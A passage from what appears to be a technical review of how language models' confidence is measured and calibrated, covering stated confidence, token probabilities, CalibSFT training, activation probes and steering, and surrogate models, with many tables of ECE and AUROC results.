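| Qwen3 8B, thinking | GSM8K | 96% | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
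| Qwen3 8B, thinking | GSMHard | 81% | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.183 | 0.028 |

Qwen3 gave nearly every final answer a probability of about 100%, whether it was right or wrong, so the answer tokens' probabilities provided almost no information about its errors. Its ECE therefore matched its error rate on both GSM8K (0.042 and 4.2%) and GSMHard (0.190 and 19.0%).

Averaging token probabilities over the whole reply gave a lower ECE than using only the answer tokens, for every model and question set. Ma and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to rise during replies that ended in a right answer and fall during those that ended in a wrong one. The differences were too small to identify an error from any single token, but they accumulated over the reply.

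However, this average does not adapt well to difficulty. Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.457 and an accuracy of 35% on GSMHard, which implies an average confidence of about 81% if the model was overconfident throughout. Its average confidence on GSM8K was at most 88%. Accuracy fell by 47 points between the two sets while confidence fell by about seven points or less, so the good result on GSM8K arose partly because the model's typical token probability happened to be close to its accuracy there.

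Dropout had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for all five models. The comparison favors it somewhat, because the researchers chose the dropout rate separately for each model and question set. Dropout also needs about five extra runs and access to the model's weights. P(True) was less accurate on the hard questions but easier to use. Appending the true-or-false question to the original reply instead of resending everything cut the tokens to process by 88%, with similar calibration.

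Ma and colleagues could also correct the estimates afterwards with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy. This often took as few as 50 questions with known answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSMHard, it cut the ECE of the answer tokens from 0.622 to 0.064. But a correction fitted on GSMHard raised ECE by 0.189 on GSM8K, and one fitted on a Qwen model raised ECE by 0.458 for Llama on GSM8K. An agency correcting a model's confidence should therefore use test questions about as hard as its real ones, and refit the correction when the model changes.

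### Narrow confidence ranges and CalibSFT

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. If the reward depends only on correctness, the model's stated confidence can become less reliable. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that two common methods of this kind made confidence less reliable in small models, and that further training on examples could restore its reliability.

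An obvious remedy is to reward calibration as well. One method, RLCR, gives each reply the reward

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier penalty. In September 2026, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, identified a problem with this approach: a model can learn only from the confidence values it tries.

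The *confidence prior* is the distribution of confidence values that a model outputs before this training. Three open-weight models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of replies, and their confidence was high even for wrong answers. The training signal for each value is proportional to how often the model uses it. If a model outputs 95% in 99 of 100 replies, the training signal for all other values combined is very small, even if one of them would earn a better reward.

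RLCR lowered the ECE of Qwen3 8B during training but did not raise its AUROC. The model mostly switched between a few confidence values that it used often, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easy one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

CalibSFT is a training stage that widens the range of values before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each reply gets a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question, q, and the reply's own correctness, z:

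target = 0.5q + 0.5z

If the model solves a question in 30 of 50 attempts, q is 0.6. Correct replies get a confidence target of 80% and incorrect ones 30%. The average target is (30 × 80% + 20 × 30%)/50, or 60%, which equals the true success rate. The targets therefore teach the model how hard the question is and still separate correct replies from incorrect ones.

The model solves many questions on every attempt or on none, so 61% of the raw confidence targets were exactly 0% or 100%. CalibSFT therefore selects an equal number of replies for each target value. The model learns the target confidence from all the selected replies but imitates the reasoning only in the correct ones.

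Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on eight sets of mathematics questions similar to the training data and eight sets of other questions, mostly factual. Before this training, the model's stated confidence had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.344 on mathematics and 0.469 on the other questions. After training only for correct answers, the average ECE was almost unchanged on mathematics, at 0.315, and worse on the other questions, at 0.515.

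The next table compares three signals after RLCR alone and after CalibSFT followed by RLCR.

| Signal | Training | Mathematics: ECE / Brier / AUROC | Other questions: ECE / Brier / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | RLCR | 0.145 / 0.144 / 0.824 | 0.312 / 0.311 / 0.694 |
| Stated confidence | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 / 0.128 / 0.863 | 0.182 / 0.232 / 0.713 |
| Token probability | RLCR | 0.150 / 0.144 / 0.836 | 0.305 / 0.312 / 0.697 |
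| Token probability | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.101 / 0.128 / 0.877 | 0.193 / 0.228 / 0.715 |
| Self-consistency | RLCR | 0.176 / 0.131 / 0.854 | 0.305 / 0.306 / 0.708 |
| Self-consistency | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.097 / 0.114 / 0.876 | 0.182 / 0.228 / 0.725 |

The choice of signal made much less difference than the training. But the study uses "token probability" and "self-consistency" in unusual senses. It calculates token probability from the probabilities of the digits in the stated confidence, not from the probability of the answer. Self-consistency is the average confidence stated in the replies that gave the most common answer, not the share of replies that agreed. All three signals are therefore versions of stated confidence, and their similarity is weak evidence of how the usual token probability or agreement rate would have performed.

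Outside mathematics, CalibSFT improved calibration more than ranking. Wang and colleagues also measured the share of questions a model could answer while keeping its error rate below a set limit, with a statistical guarantee. On mathematics with a 10% limit, CalibSFT raised this share from 31% to 63%. On the other questions, even with a 20% limit, the share rose only from zero to 20%. A model trained to state calibrated confidence on one kind of question may be of limited use on another.

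### Calibration figures for closed models

Outside researchers have published most of the available calibration figures for closed models, since none of the developers' documents that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed included any. The tests differ too much to rank the models across them.

*ConfidenceBench* used 200 private multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known texts and facts a model could not know. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 model versions did worse. The benchmark's list of models gives a reasoning level only for GPT-5, so the other scores do not isolate the effect of reasoning.

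*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude's accuracy was only 41%, so its low ECE did not come from getting most answers right. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2 was off by 0.8 percentage points and Gemini by 12. Other models were usually off by 70 to 90 points.

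In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which covers newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence of 90% or more. In one condition, its 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5% and an accuracy of 82.9%. Checking only answers below 90% would have missed nearly all of the model's mistakes. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely. In another condition, 120 of 167 wrong answers across models from six developers had a confidence of about 80% or higher.

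These figures suggest that some, but not all, large commercial models share the narrow range Wang and colleagues found in small open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole scale in *ConfidenceBench* and was right more often when it stated higher confidence. Vendors do not say whether they train for calibrated confidence, so an evaluator has to check each model.

Of the results from open-weight models, the benefit of reasoning over no reasoning is the easiest to check through an API. Evaluators can run GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the same questions with reasoning on and off. With GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, they can only compare effort levels. That comparison would still be worthwhile, because the published tests of effort levels used much older models, such as o3-mini and GPT-5.

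The token-probability results are much harder to reproduce with only API access. Averaging over the whole reply requires logprobs for the reasoning, which no current OpenAI or Anthropic model returns, and dropout requires access to the weights. An evaluator can still estimate P(True) from repeated verdicts. But if the model reasons before each verdict, the estimate measures something different from the single-token probability that Ma and colleagues used.

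## Experiments that change the question, and studies inside open-weight models

A confidence signal can do well on a benchmark even if it doesn't depend on the answer it is rating. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, each with ten answers. One simulated signal gave only the chance of success on the question, so right and wrong answers to the same question always received the same confidence. It still had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. To learn what a real signal depends on, researchers change the prompt or the answer while holding the rest fixed, or they alter the model's internal computation.

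### The same answers after different prompts

Kim and Kang tested how much the comparison between stated confidence and token probability depends on the measurement method. Five open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, giving 20 model-dataset combinations. Each model gave a short answer and stated the probability that the answer was correct. Kim and Kang then computed the token probability of that answer after several prompts, while keeping the answer, its stated confidence and its grade (right or wrong) fixed.

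| Text before the answer | Average token probability | AUROC of token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Question followed by "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question alone, with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| Instruction to give only a short answer | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| Original prompt, asking for an answer and its probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token probabilities ranked answers less well than stated confidence when read after the bare question, almost equally well with the instruction to give a short answer, and better with the original prompt. The likely reason is that a chat model usually replies to a plain question with a sentence, so "Astana" on its own is an improbable reply even if the model names that city every time.

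The ECE results also depended on the prompt, although the averages don't show this. Token probability had an average ECE of 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 after the original prompt, compared with 0.433 for stated confidence. But the token probabilities were too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the original prompt. The gap in ECE between stated confidence and token probability averaged 0.304 after the bare question, and changing the prompt moved it by 0.287. Changing the prompt also changed which signal was better in eight combinations under ECE and eight under AUROC, counting only cases where the margins of error supported the result under both prompts.

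Other choices mattered less. Of these, requiring an exact match with the official answer, instead of accepting answers that contain it, had the largest effect. It changed the ECE gap by 0.181 with the bare question but by only 0.005 with the original prompt. The prompt's effect was at least as large in four bigger models, of up to 72 billion parameters. It was much smaller when the models saw the options and answered with a letter, and the AUROC ranking never switched in that format. The medical study's advantage for token probability is therefore more reliable than comparisons on free-text questions.

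A tester with only API access has less choice of prompt. Xia and colleagues note that GPT-4o's API does not return the probabilities of text the tester supplies, so the tester can read an answer's token probability only after the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang recommend using that prompt anyway when a model scores its own answer. The tester should still publish the full wording, because most of the change in ranking came from the instruction to answer briefly, while the request for a probability barely affected it.

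### Right and wrong answers supplied by the tester

Kim and Kang also wrote an answer into the model's reply and let the model add only the probability. On average, the official answer got 5.6 percentage points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The two got equal confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got more in 22%. The answer still affected the models' confidence, since the official answer to some other question got only 18% on average. In the Kazakhstan example, "Almaty" would get nearly as much confidence as "Astana", while "photosynthesis" would get far less.

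The wording of a correct answer could affect a model's confidence more than whether an answer was correct. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and confidence was 11.4 points higher for the main form than for the first alternative. The main form was also much closer to how the models wrote the answer. On questions a model had got wrong, its confidence in its own answer was 4.4 points higher than in another model's wrong answer and about the same as in the official answer.

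*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation than when it appeared in the user's. The paired prompts were otherwise identical. Presenting an answer as someone else's might therefore reduce overconfidence, but it would not by itself help the model tell a plausible error from the truth.

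### Changes in wording and changes in meaning

Xia and colleagues turned these ideas into three scores, which need no official answers. *Robustness* measures whether confidence stays the same when the prompt changes but the answer does not. *Stability* measures whether answers with the same meaning get the same confidence. Both are 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence values, so 1 is perfect. *Sensitivity* measures whether confidence changes when the meaning of the answer does:

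sensitivity = (1/N) × Σᵢ |D(different)ᵢ − D(same)ᵢ|

To compute it, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and had GPT-4o group them by meaning. D(different) is the average difference in confidence between answers in the largest group and answers in the smallest. D(same) is the average difference within the largest group.

The first version of the study tested nine models, from a seven-billion-parameter OLMo to GPT-4o, on 4,000 factual questions. The table shows averages over the models.

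| Signal | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.904 | 0.993 | 0.065 | 0.629 |
| Token probability | 0.916 | 0.973 | 0.194 | 0.729 |
| P(True) | 0.939 | 0.985 | 0.229 | 0.774 |
| Random numbers | 0.728 | 0.754 | 0.091 | 0.489 |

Stated confidence was very stable, but when the meaning of the answer changed, it changed less than random numbers did. When asked "What genre is Amen?", a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model stated 85–95% confidence in answers that included drama, rap, rock and reggae, although the official answer is situation comedy. An expanded version of the study, with 11 models and ten methods, also found that most methods were highly robust and stable but had low sensitivity.

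The sensitivity of stated confidence varied widely between models. It was 0.105 for GPT-4o, 0.119 for the Mistral model and 0.150 for Llama 3.3 70B, all above the random baseline of about 0.085 for those models. It was only 0.026 for Qwen2.5 72B, so size alone does not explain the differences. Sensitivity is useful only alongside AUROC, because it does not depend on direction, and a signal that gave wrong answers much more confidence than right ones would also score high.

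The robustness comparison tests stated confidence more harshly than the other signals. Xia and colleagues used seven versions of the request for confidence, including different scales and a list of phrases such as "almost certain". For one question, GPT-4o's stated confidence in an unchanged answer ranged from 5% to 95%. They tested the other signals only with small changes to the instruction to answer. Under those same small changes, stated confidence had a robustness of 0.968, higher than that of token probability or P(True). An evaluator can avoid most of the variation caused by the confidence request by choosing one format and keeping it.

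### Where a model computes its stated confidence

These experiments use only the model's inputs and outputs. With an open-weight model, researchers can also read and change its *activations*, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used activations to investigate whether a model forms its confidence only when it reaches the request for a rating, or forms it automatically after answering and retrieves it later.

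Their main tests used Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions, with instructions to give a rating without reasoning first. They focused on two positions in the text, the line break just after the answer and the colon just before the rating. A model processes text in order, so at the line break it has not yet reached the colon where it must give a rating. They intervened in five ways:

- *Steering* adds a fixed pattern to the activations, here the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence cases. At the line break it raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the colon it worked best in layers 30 to 35.
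- *Patching* restores part of a damaged computation. The researchers overwrote the answer with averaged values, which cut confidence to the lowest level, and then restored the original activations at one position. Restoring the line break brought back part of the confidence, and restoring the colon brought back nearly all of it.
- *Noising* replaces the activations at one position with an average. This partly disrupted the rating at both positions.
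- *Swapping* moves activations from one question to another. A low-confidence line break lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, although the question and answer stayed the same.
- *Attention blocking* stops one position from reading another. With a short prompt, blocking the colon from reading the line break changed 21% of the ratings. Blocking it from reading the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did.

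Together, the interventions are good evidence that the model forms a confidence estimate right after the answer and retrieves it later. Most of the pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model.

There is less evidence on what this stored confidence represents. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. But even with this additional information, stated confidence was no better at finding errors than the answer's average token probability (AUROC 0.71 against 0.75). An answer such as "Almaty" can also fit the question well and still be wrong.

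### A separate signal for accuracy

If a model's activations contain better information about correctness than its stated confidence does, the problem is how the model turns that information into a number. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for this information in three models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They trained a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the activations, to predict how often a model would get a question right in 50 attempts. For Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy.

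A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). Miao and Ungar infer that the model represents its chance of success separately from the confidence it states. Steering along the confidence direction changed the stated confidence as expected. On mathematics problems, Llama's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% with strong downward steering and 86% with strong upward steering.

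They also compared the directions for confidence and accuracy under different prompts. The cosine similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its chance of solving a problem, and fell as low as −0.63 when it rated and solved the problem in one reply. They call this "reasoning contamination". The combined prompt asked for the rating before the solution, so the result does not directly apply to models that reason first. Their stated confidence usually improves with reasoning.

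Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose how strongly to steer each question. ECE fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. Part of this gain would probably have been possible without steering, because the method uses questions with known answers to adjust the probe's output, while the unsteered confidence got no such adjustment.

The near right angle is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles too. Miao and Ungar checked groups of ten directions and found them about as far apart as random groups. That rules out a strong hidden overlap, but two probes at right angles can still make related predictions if the activations they use tend to vary together. Their accuracy probe also uses activations from before the model begins to answer, so, like the simulated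 signal that scored well without using the answers, it can measure how hard the question is for the model but not whether a particular answer is right.

Two other studies reach different conclusions about how much information the stated number loses. In the forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues tested, a probe and stated confidence ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% were right 70% of the time. On questions like these, someone with only API access could use past results to correct the stated confidence and would not need the probe. On questions from one unfamiliar source, however, the AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.587, and rescaling would not fix that.

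Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found a much larger loss in Gemma 3 4B. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the uncertainty in the first token's probabilities and 0.837 for the best of six probes. Nearly 98% of the stated ratings were at the top of the scale, so they could convey little of the information in the model's activations.

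*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training cut the average overconfidence of Llama 3 8B from 52 percentage points to under 5. The training did this mainly by changing how the model's late layers turn activations into a confidence, which suggests that the activations already contained usable information.

### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

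*Wired for Overconfidence* looks for the parts of a model that produce high ratings for wrong answers. The experiments used Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, with a check on Qwen2.5 7B. A model first answered a question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99. To measure how strongly the model favored high ratings, the researchers subtracted the average logit of six low values from the average logit of six high ones. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one and recorded how this difference changed.

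They then selected the cases where the correct answer sharply lowered this preference, and traced the change to components mostly in the middle and late layers. Fewer than 0.6% of the connections between components accounted for 74–79% of the preference for high ratings. Within each model, mostly the same components appeared across datasets, but the two models relied on different kinds of component.

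Weakening ten of these components improved calibration. When the researchers replaced the components' activations with averages, Llama's ECE on PopQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.570 to 0.018, and its Brier score fell from 0.495 to 0.161. Moderate steering gave a worse ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146), which suggests that the replacement also removed some of the information that separates right answers from wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, the best settings cut ECE by 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama.

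A control experiment with Qwen2.5 3B on PopQA changes what the result means. The researchers replaced the model's wrong answer with four kinds of text. In the table's example, the model had answered "architect" to a question about Henry Feilden's occupation.

| Replacement | Example | Change in preference for high ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "politician" | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | "political leader" | −8.24 |
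| Plausible wrong answer | "priest" | −7.71 |
| Unrelated text of similar length | "board game" | −8.68 |

The drop was about the same whether the new answer was right, wrong or absurd. These components therefore seem to add confidence because the answer is the model's own, whether or not it is correct. But the researchers had selected cases where the correct answer lowered confidence. In other cases the correct answer raised it, and different components were responsible. The experiment therefore does not show that the whole model ignores correctness.

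An API user can get a similar improvement in calibration without changing any of the model's components. *Platt scaling*, another correction fitted on questions with known answers, cut ECE on Llama's PopQA answers to 0.008, lower than any of the internal interventions did.

### Internal estimate or learned phrasing

Researchers disagree about whether stated confidence is a form of introspection. Some think the model has partial access to an internal estimate of whether it is right, and loses some of that information when it puts the estimate into words. Others think it has learned from human writing which expressions of confidence go with which kinds of answer, so it gives plausible answers high numbers. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier results suggesting that models' confidence scores mimic the language of their training data.

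The internal studies count against the simplest version of the learned-phrasing view, in which a model picks a conventional number only when asked for one. Gemma formed a confidence estimate just after the answer, and moving its activations to another question moved the rating too. But learned phrasing could also work through an internal judgment of how plausible the answer looks. Kim and Kang's results fit that version well, since absurd answers got low confidence, plausible errors got almost as much as correct answers, and familiar wording got more than unfamiliar wording.

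*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, which has the same lead author as the Gemma study, offers a third explanation, that a model's stated confidence reflects how ready it is to stand by its answer. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". In the four models that answered directly, numerical ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC typically 0.20 higher. For token probability, the difference was 0.02.

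Stated confidence would also predict the decision well if the model withheld every answer below some level of confidence. To address this objection, the study removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness at close to chance level. This test assumes that token probability captures the model's evidence for its answer. Even without that assumption, stated confidence added little information about correctness beyond token probability, at least in these models. In Gemma 4 31B, steering along the confidence direction also changed how often the model withheld its answer.

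To introspect in the ordinary sense, a model would need information about itself that an outside observer lacks, not just an internal state that influences the rating. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews this question and describes the evidence as mixed. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, and it appeared to use information that its past behavior did not contain. Song and colleagues asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

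The evidence best supports a position between the two views. A model's stated confidence does come from an internal state, but that state seems to depend heavily on how plausible the answer looks and whether the model is committed to it, and only partly on whether the answer is right. Stated confidence should therefore work well when wrong answers look strange and badly when they look reasonable. Reasonable-looking errors are the greater concern for an intelligence analyst, who would probably notice a strange answer without help.

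### What an outside evaluator can repeat

Most of the manipulations need only text. An evaluator can reword the request for confidence, supply right and wrong answers, or ask a model whether it stands by its earlier answer. Kim and Kang's datasets contain 3,972 questions, so having a model rate the official answer and one plausible wrong answer to each would take 7,944 replies. At 1,000 output tokens per reply, that would cost about $200 on Claude Opus 5.

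Kim and Kang put the supplied answer at the start of the model's reply, which Anthropic and Google no longer allow on recent models. A tester can instead put it in the question or in an earlier turn of the conversation. Models are more confident in answers that appear in their own turns, so every supplied answer should go in the same place.

Reasoning could also change the outcome considerably. Kim and Kang tested models that did not reason first. A model that reasons can work out that the capital is Astana before it rates "Almaty", and may then give the wrong answer a very low number. The 5.6-point gap therefore probably understates what GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 could do on questions they can solve. There is less reason to expect an improvement on questions where they make plausible mistakes themselves.

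Probes, steering, patching and the other internal methods require weights, so nobody outside the vendors can apply them to closed models. These studies also used mostly small models. Miao and Ungar, Cacioli, Sarfati and colleagues, and *Wired for Overconfidence* used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, and the largest model with internal results here has 31 billion. Miao and Ungar leave open whether their findings hold at larger scales.

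Small open-weight models can still show that a mechanism is possible and suggest what to look for in a closed one. The finding that a model forms its confidence right after answering is the most likely to carry over, since it held in models from three developers. Specific components will not carry over, because they differed even between two models of the same size. The numbers will not carry over either, since sensitivity varied among Xia and colleagues' larger models.

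Researchers can connect the two kinds of evidence by making the same changes to the questions they give a closed model and an open-weight model whose internals have been studied. If both models assign nearly as much confidence to plausible errors as to correct answers, a shared cause becomes more likely, though different mechanisms could produce the same behavior. The closed model's results on these tests matter more than the cause for deciding whether to rely on its stated confidence.

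## Experiments with replacements for missing token probabilities

When a vendor withholds a model's token probabilities, an evaluator can use a second model's probabilities instead, ask the original model for its confidence several times, or train a separate model to predict which answers are right. All three methods work when the vendor's API returns only text. Retraining a model to state accurate confidence requires its weights, so only the vendor can do that for a closed model.

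### Surrogate models

A *surrogate model* is a second model whose token probabilities the evaluator can read, usually an open-weight model run locally. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, tried surrogates because GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 returned no probabilities. They gave each multiple-choice question to both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, took GPT-4's answer, and used the probability Llama assigned to its own answer as the confidence in that answer from GPT-4. Llama was not given GPT-4's answer and may have chosen a different one.

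They also mixed the surrogate's confidence with the confidence GPT-4 stated:

c = (1 − α) × c_stated + α × c_surrogate

The best α for GPT-4 was 0.4, so if GPT-4 states 90% and Llama's probability is 60%, the mixture is 78%. Over 12 question sets, the average AUROC was 0.65 for GPT-4's stated confidence, 0.66 for the surrogate and 0.70 for the mixture. Replacing the single stated confidence with one combined from several samples raised the mixture's AUROC to 0.74. The surrogate helped GPT-3.5 far more, raising its AUROC from 0.51 to 0.71. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

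The method works because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for another. Correctness on the same questions had a correlation of 0.39 between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4, compared with 0.19 between GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B, which was a worse surrogate. But a surrogate that isn't given GPT-4's answer can only flag difficult questions. On medical questions, the surrogate's confidence distinguished GPT-4's right and wrong answers less well than GPT-4's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.67 against 0.72).

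The obvious improvement is to show the surrogate the answer. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, did this for agents, which act by writing code or calling tools such as a database. The surrogate reads the conversation, the descriptions of the tools and the proposed action. The researchers then read its probabilities in several ways, of which two matter most here:

- The *verdict* is the probability of "yes" when the surrogate is asked whether the action is correct. It is P(True) with a different model as the judge.
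- The *likelihood* is how probable the surrogate finds the values in the tool call, such as a date or a customer's name.

Common values look likely whatever the user asked for, so one version of the likelihood corrects for this:

score = log p(values | context and request) − log p(values | context without the request)

If a date has a probability of 0.30 with the request and 0.03 without it, the score is ln 10, or about 2.3. A default value with a probability of 0.30 in both cases scores zero.

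Zhao and colleagues tested five unnamed agent models, including two sizes of a closed frontier model. On AppWorld, an interactive coding test, the surrogate's verdict had an AUROC of 0.894, against 0.788 for the agent's stated confidence. On 139 solutions to hard programming problems, the figures were 0.825 and 0.598, but this test used a larger surrogate than the usual Qwen3 32B. The surrogate helps most where the agent is badly overconfident, and its advantage over five datasets together was only 0.022.

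The surrogate's likelihood also did better than repeated sampling when the agent rarely varied its replies. The closed models produced the same tool call 94–96% of the time, so agreement among five samples had an AUROC of only 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.77 for the surrogate's likelihood. Two open-weight models gave more varied replies. For them, agreement reached 0.76–0.81 and the surrogate had no clear advantage.

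In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3 32B as the judge and compared its stated confidence, from 0 to 100, with the token probability of its "yes" verdict. Using the probability instead of the stated confidence raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of six datasets. An evaluator who runs a surrogate should therefore use its token probabilities instead of asking it to state its confidence.

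Surrogates did much worse in a test on longer tasks. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, used Qwen 3.8 27B as the surrogate for agents running on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. Their confidence score was the geometric mean of the probabilities the surrogate assigned to the tokens in each agent's final action. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, this score had an ECE of 0.10 but an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. It looked calibrated because its average, 69%, was close to the agents' 73% success rate, but it did not separate successes from failures. AUROC was 0.46 on a second benchmark and 0.61 on a third.

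The two studies' results probably differ because they scored different things. A long task may end with a routine message whose probability has little to do with whether the earlier steps were right. The surrogate can also give a correct but unusual tool call a lower probability than a wrong one that looks more natural. Zhao and colleagues therefore used graded examples to decide, for each type of task, whether a high likelihood suggested a right or a wrong answer. An evaluator who skips this step could send right answers for review and accept wrong ones.

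A surrogate needs little compute because it reads the action in one pass instead of writing a reply. A 14-billion-parameter model took 123–159 milliseconds per tool call on a single GPU. But the evaluator needs the text the agent saw, which closed agent software may not expose. Zhao and colleagues limit their claims to actions that a reader can judge from the request and the context. If an answer depends on a fact outside the text, such as what a ship is carrying, the surrogate may be unable to check it.

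### Repeated and averaged stated confidence

Stated confidence is limited partly because models use so few different numbers. GPT-4 gave only eight different values over the 12 question sets, and it stated 90% for half its answers. Llama 2 70B's token probabilities took 1,456 different values. This explains why Shrivastava and colleagues gained almost as much when they gave Llama's probabilities a weight (α) of only 0.001 as they did with the best mixture. If GPT-4 states 90% for two answers and Llama's probabilities are 0.80 and 0.40, the mixtures are 89.99% and 89.95%, which breaks the tie. For GPT-4, tie-breaking alone raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.69.

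Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found the same clustering in newer models. They tested Qwen3 32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two tasks about the sentiment of film reviews, one about the topics of questions and one about whether products matched a search. On the simpler sentiment task, Qwen stated only eight distinct confidence values, and more than half of its estimates were exactly 95%. This is probably because models favor certain numbers and because round percentages such as 90% are common in their training text. Neither reasoning nor a scale from 0 to 9 removed the clusters, and on that scale most answers got an 8 or a 9.

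When confidence values cluster, an evaluator has few thresholds to choose from. Suppose a team wants at least 98% of the accepted answers on the sentiment task to be right. Setting aside the least confident 23.6% of Qwen's answers gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest, just short of the target. The next possible threshold meant setting aside 39.7%, because the answers in between all had the same confidence.

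One remedy is to ask several times at a temperature of 1 and average the numbers. Another is to read the probabilities of the digits in a single reply. For a two-digit confidence, the formula is

confidence = Σ_d 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ_d d × P(units digit = d)

where d runs from 0 to 9. Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The result is 88 + 3.5, or 91.5%, where the written reply would just give 95%. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true, but the tens digit matters far more. With digit probabilities, the team in the example could reach 98% accuracy by setting aside 28.1% of the answers.

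The table gives averages over the four tasks, without reasoning. AUARC (higher is better) is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots accuracy as the evaluator sets aside more of the least confident answers. Cost includes input and output tokens and is relative to asking only for the answer.

| Method | Qwen3 32B: AUROC / ECE / AUARC | Cost | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: AUROC / ECE / AUARC | Cost |
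|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.623 / 0.283 / 0.723 | 1.0× | Not available | – |
| Agreement among four replies | 0.573 / 0.296 / 0.683 | 4.0× | 0.579 / 0.266 / 0.703 | 4.0× |
| One stated confidence | 0.661 / 0.235 / 0.713 | 1.7× | 0.691 / 0.184 / 0.771 | 1.9× |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.678 / 0.238 / 0.734 | 6.8× | 0.705 / 0.187 / 0.790 | 7.4× |
| Two guesses, each with a confidence, in one reply | 0.689 / 0.202 / 0.731 | 2.3× | 0.710 / 0.131 / 0.775 | 2.6× |
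| Digit probabilities of one stated confidence | 0.670 / 0.234 / 0.736 | 1.7× | Not available | – |

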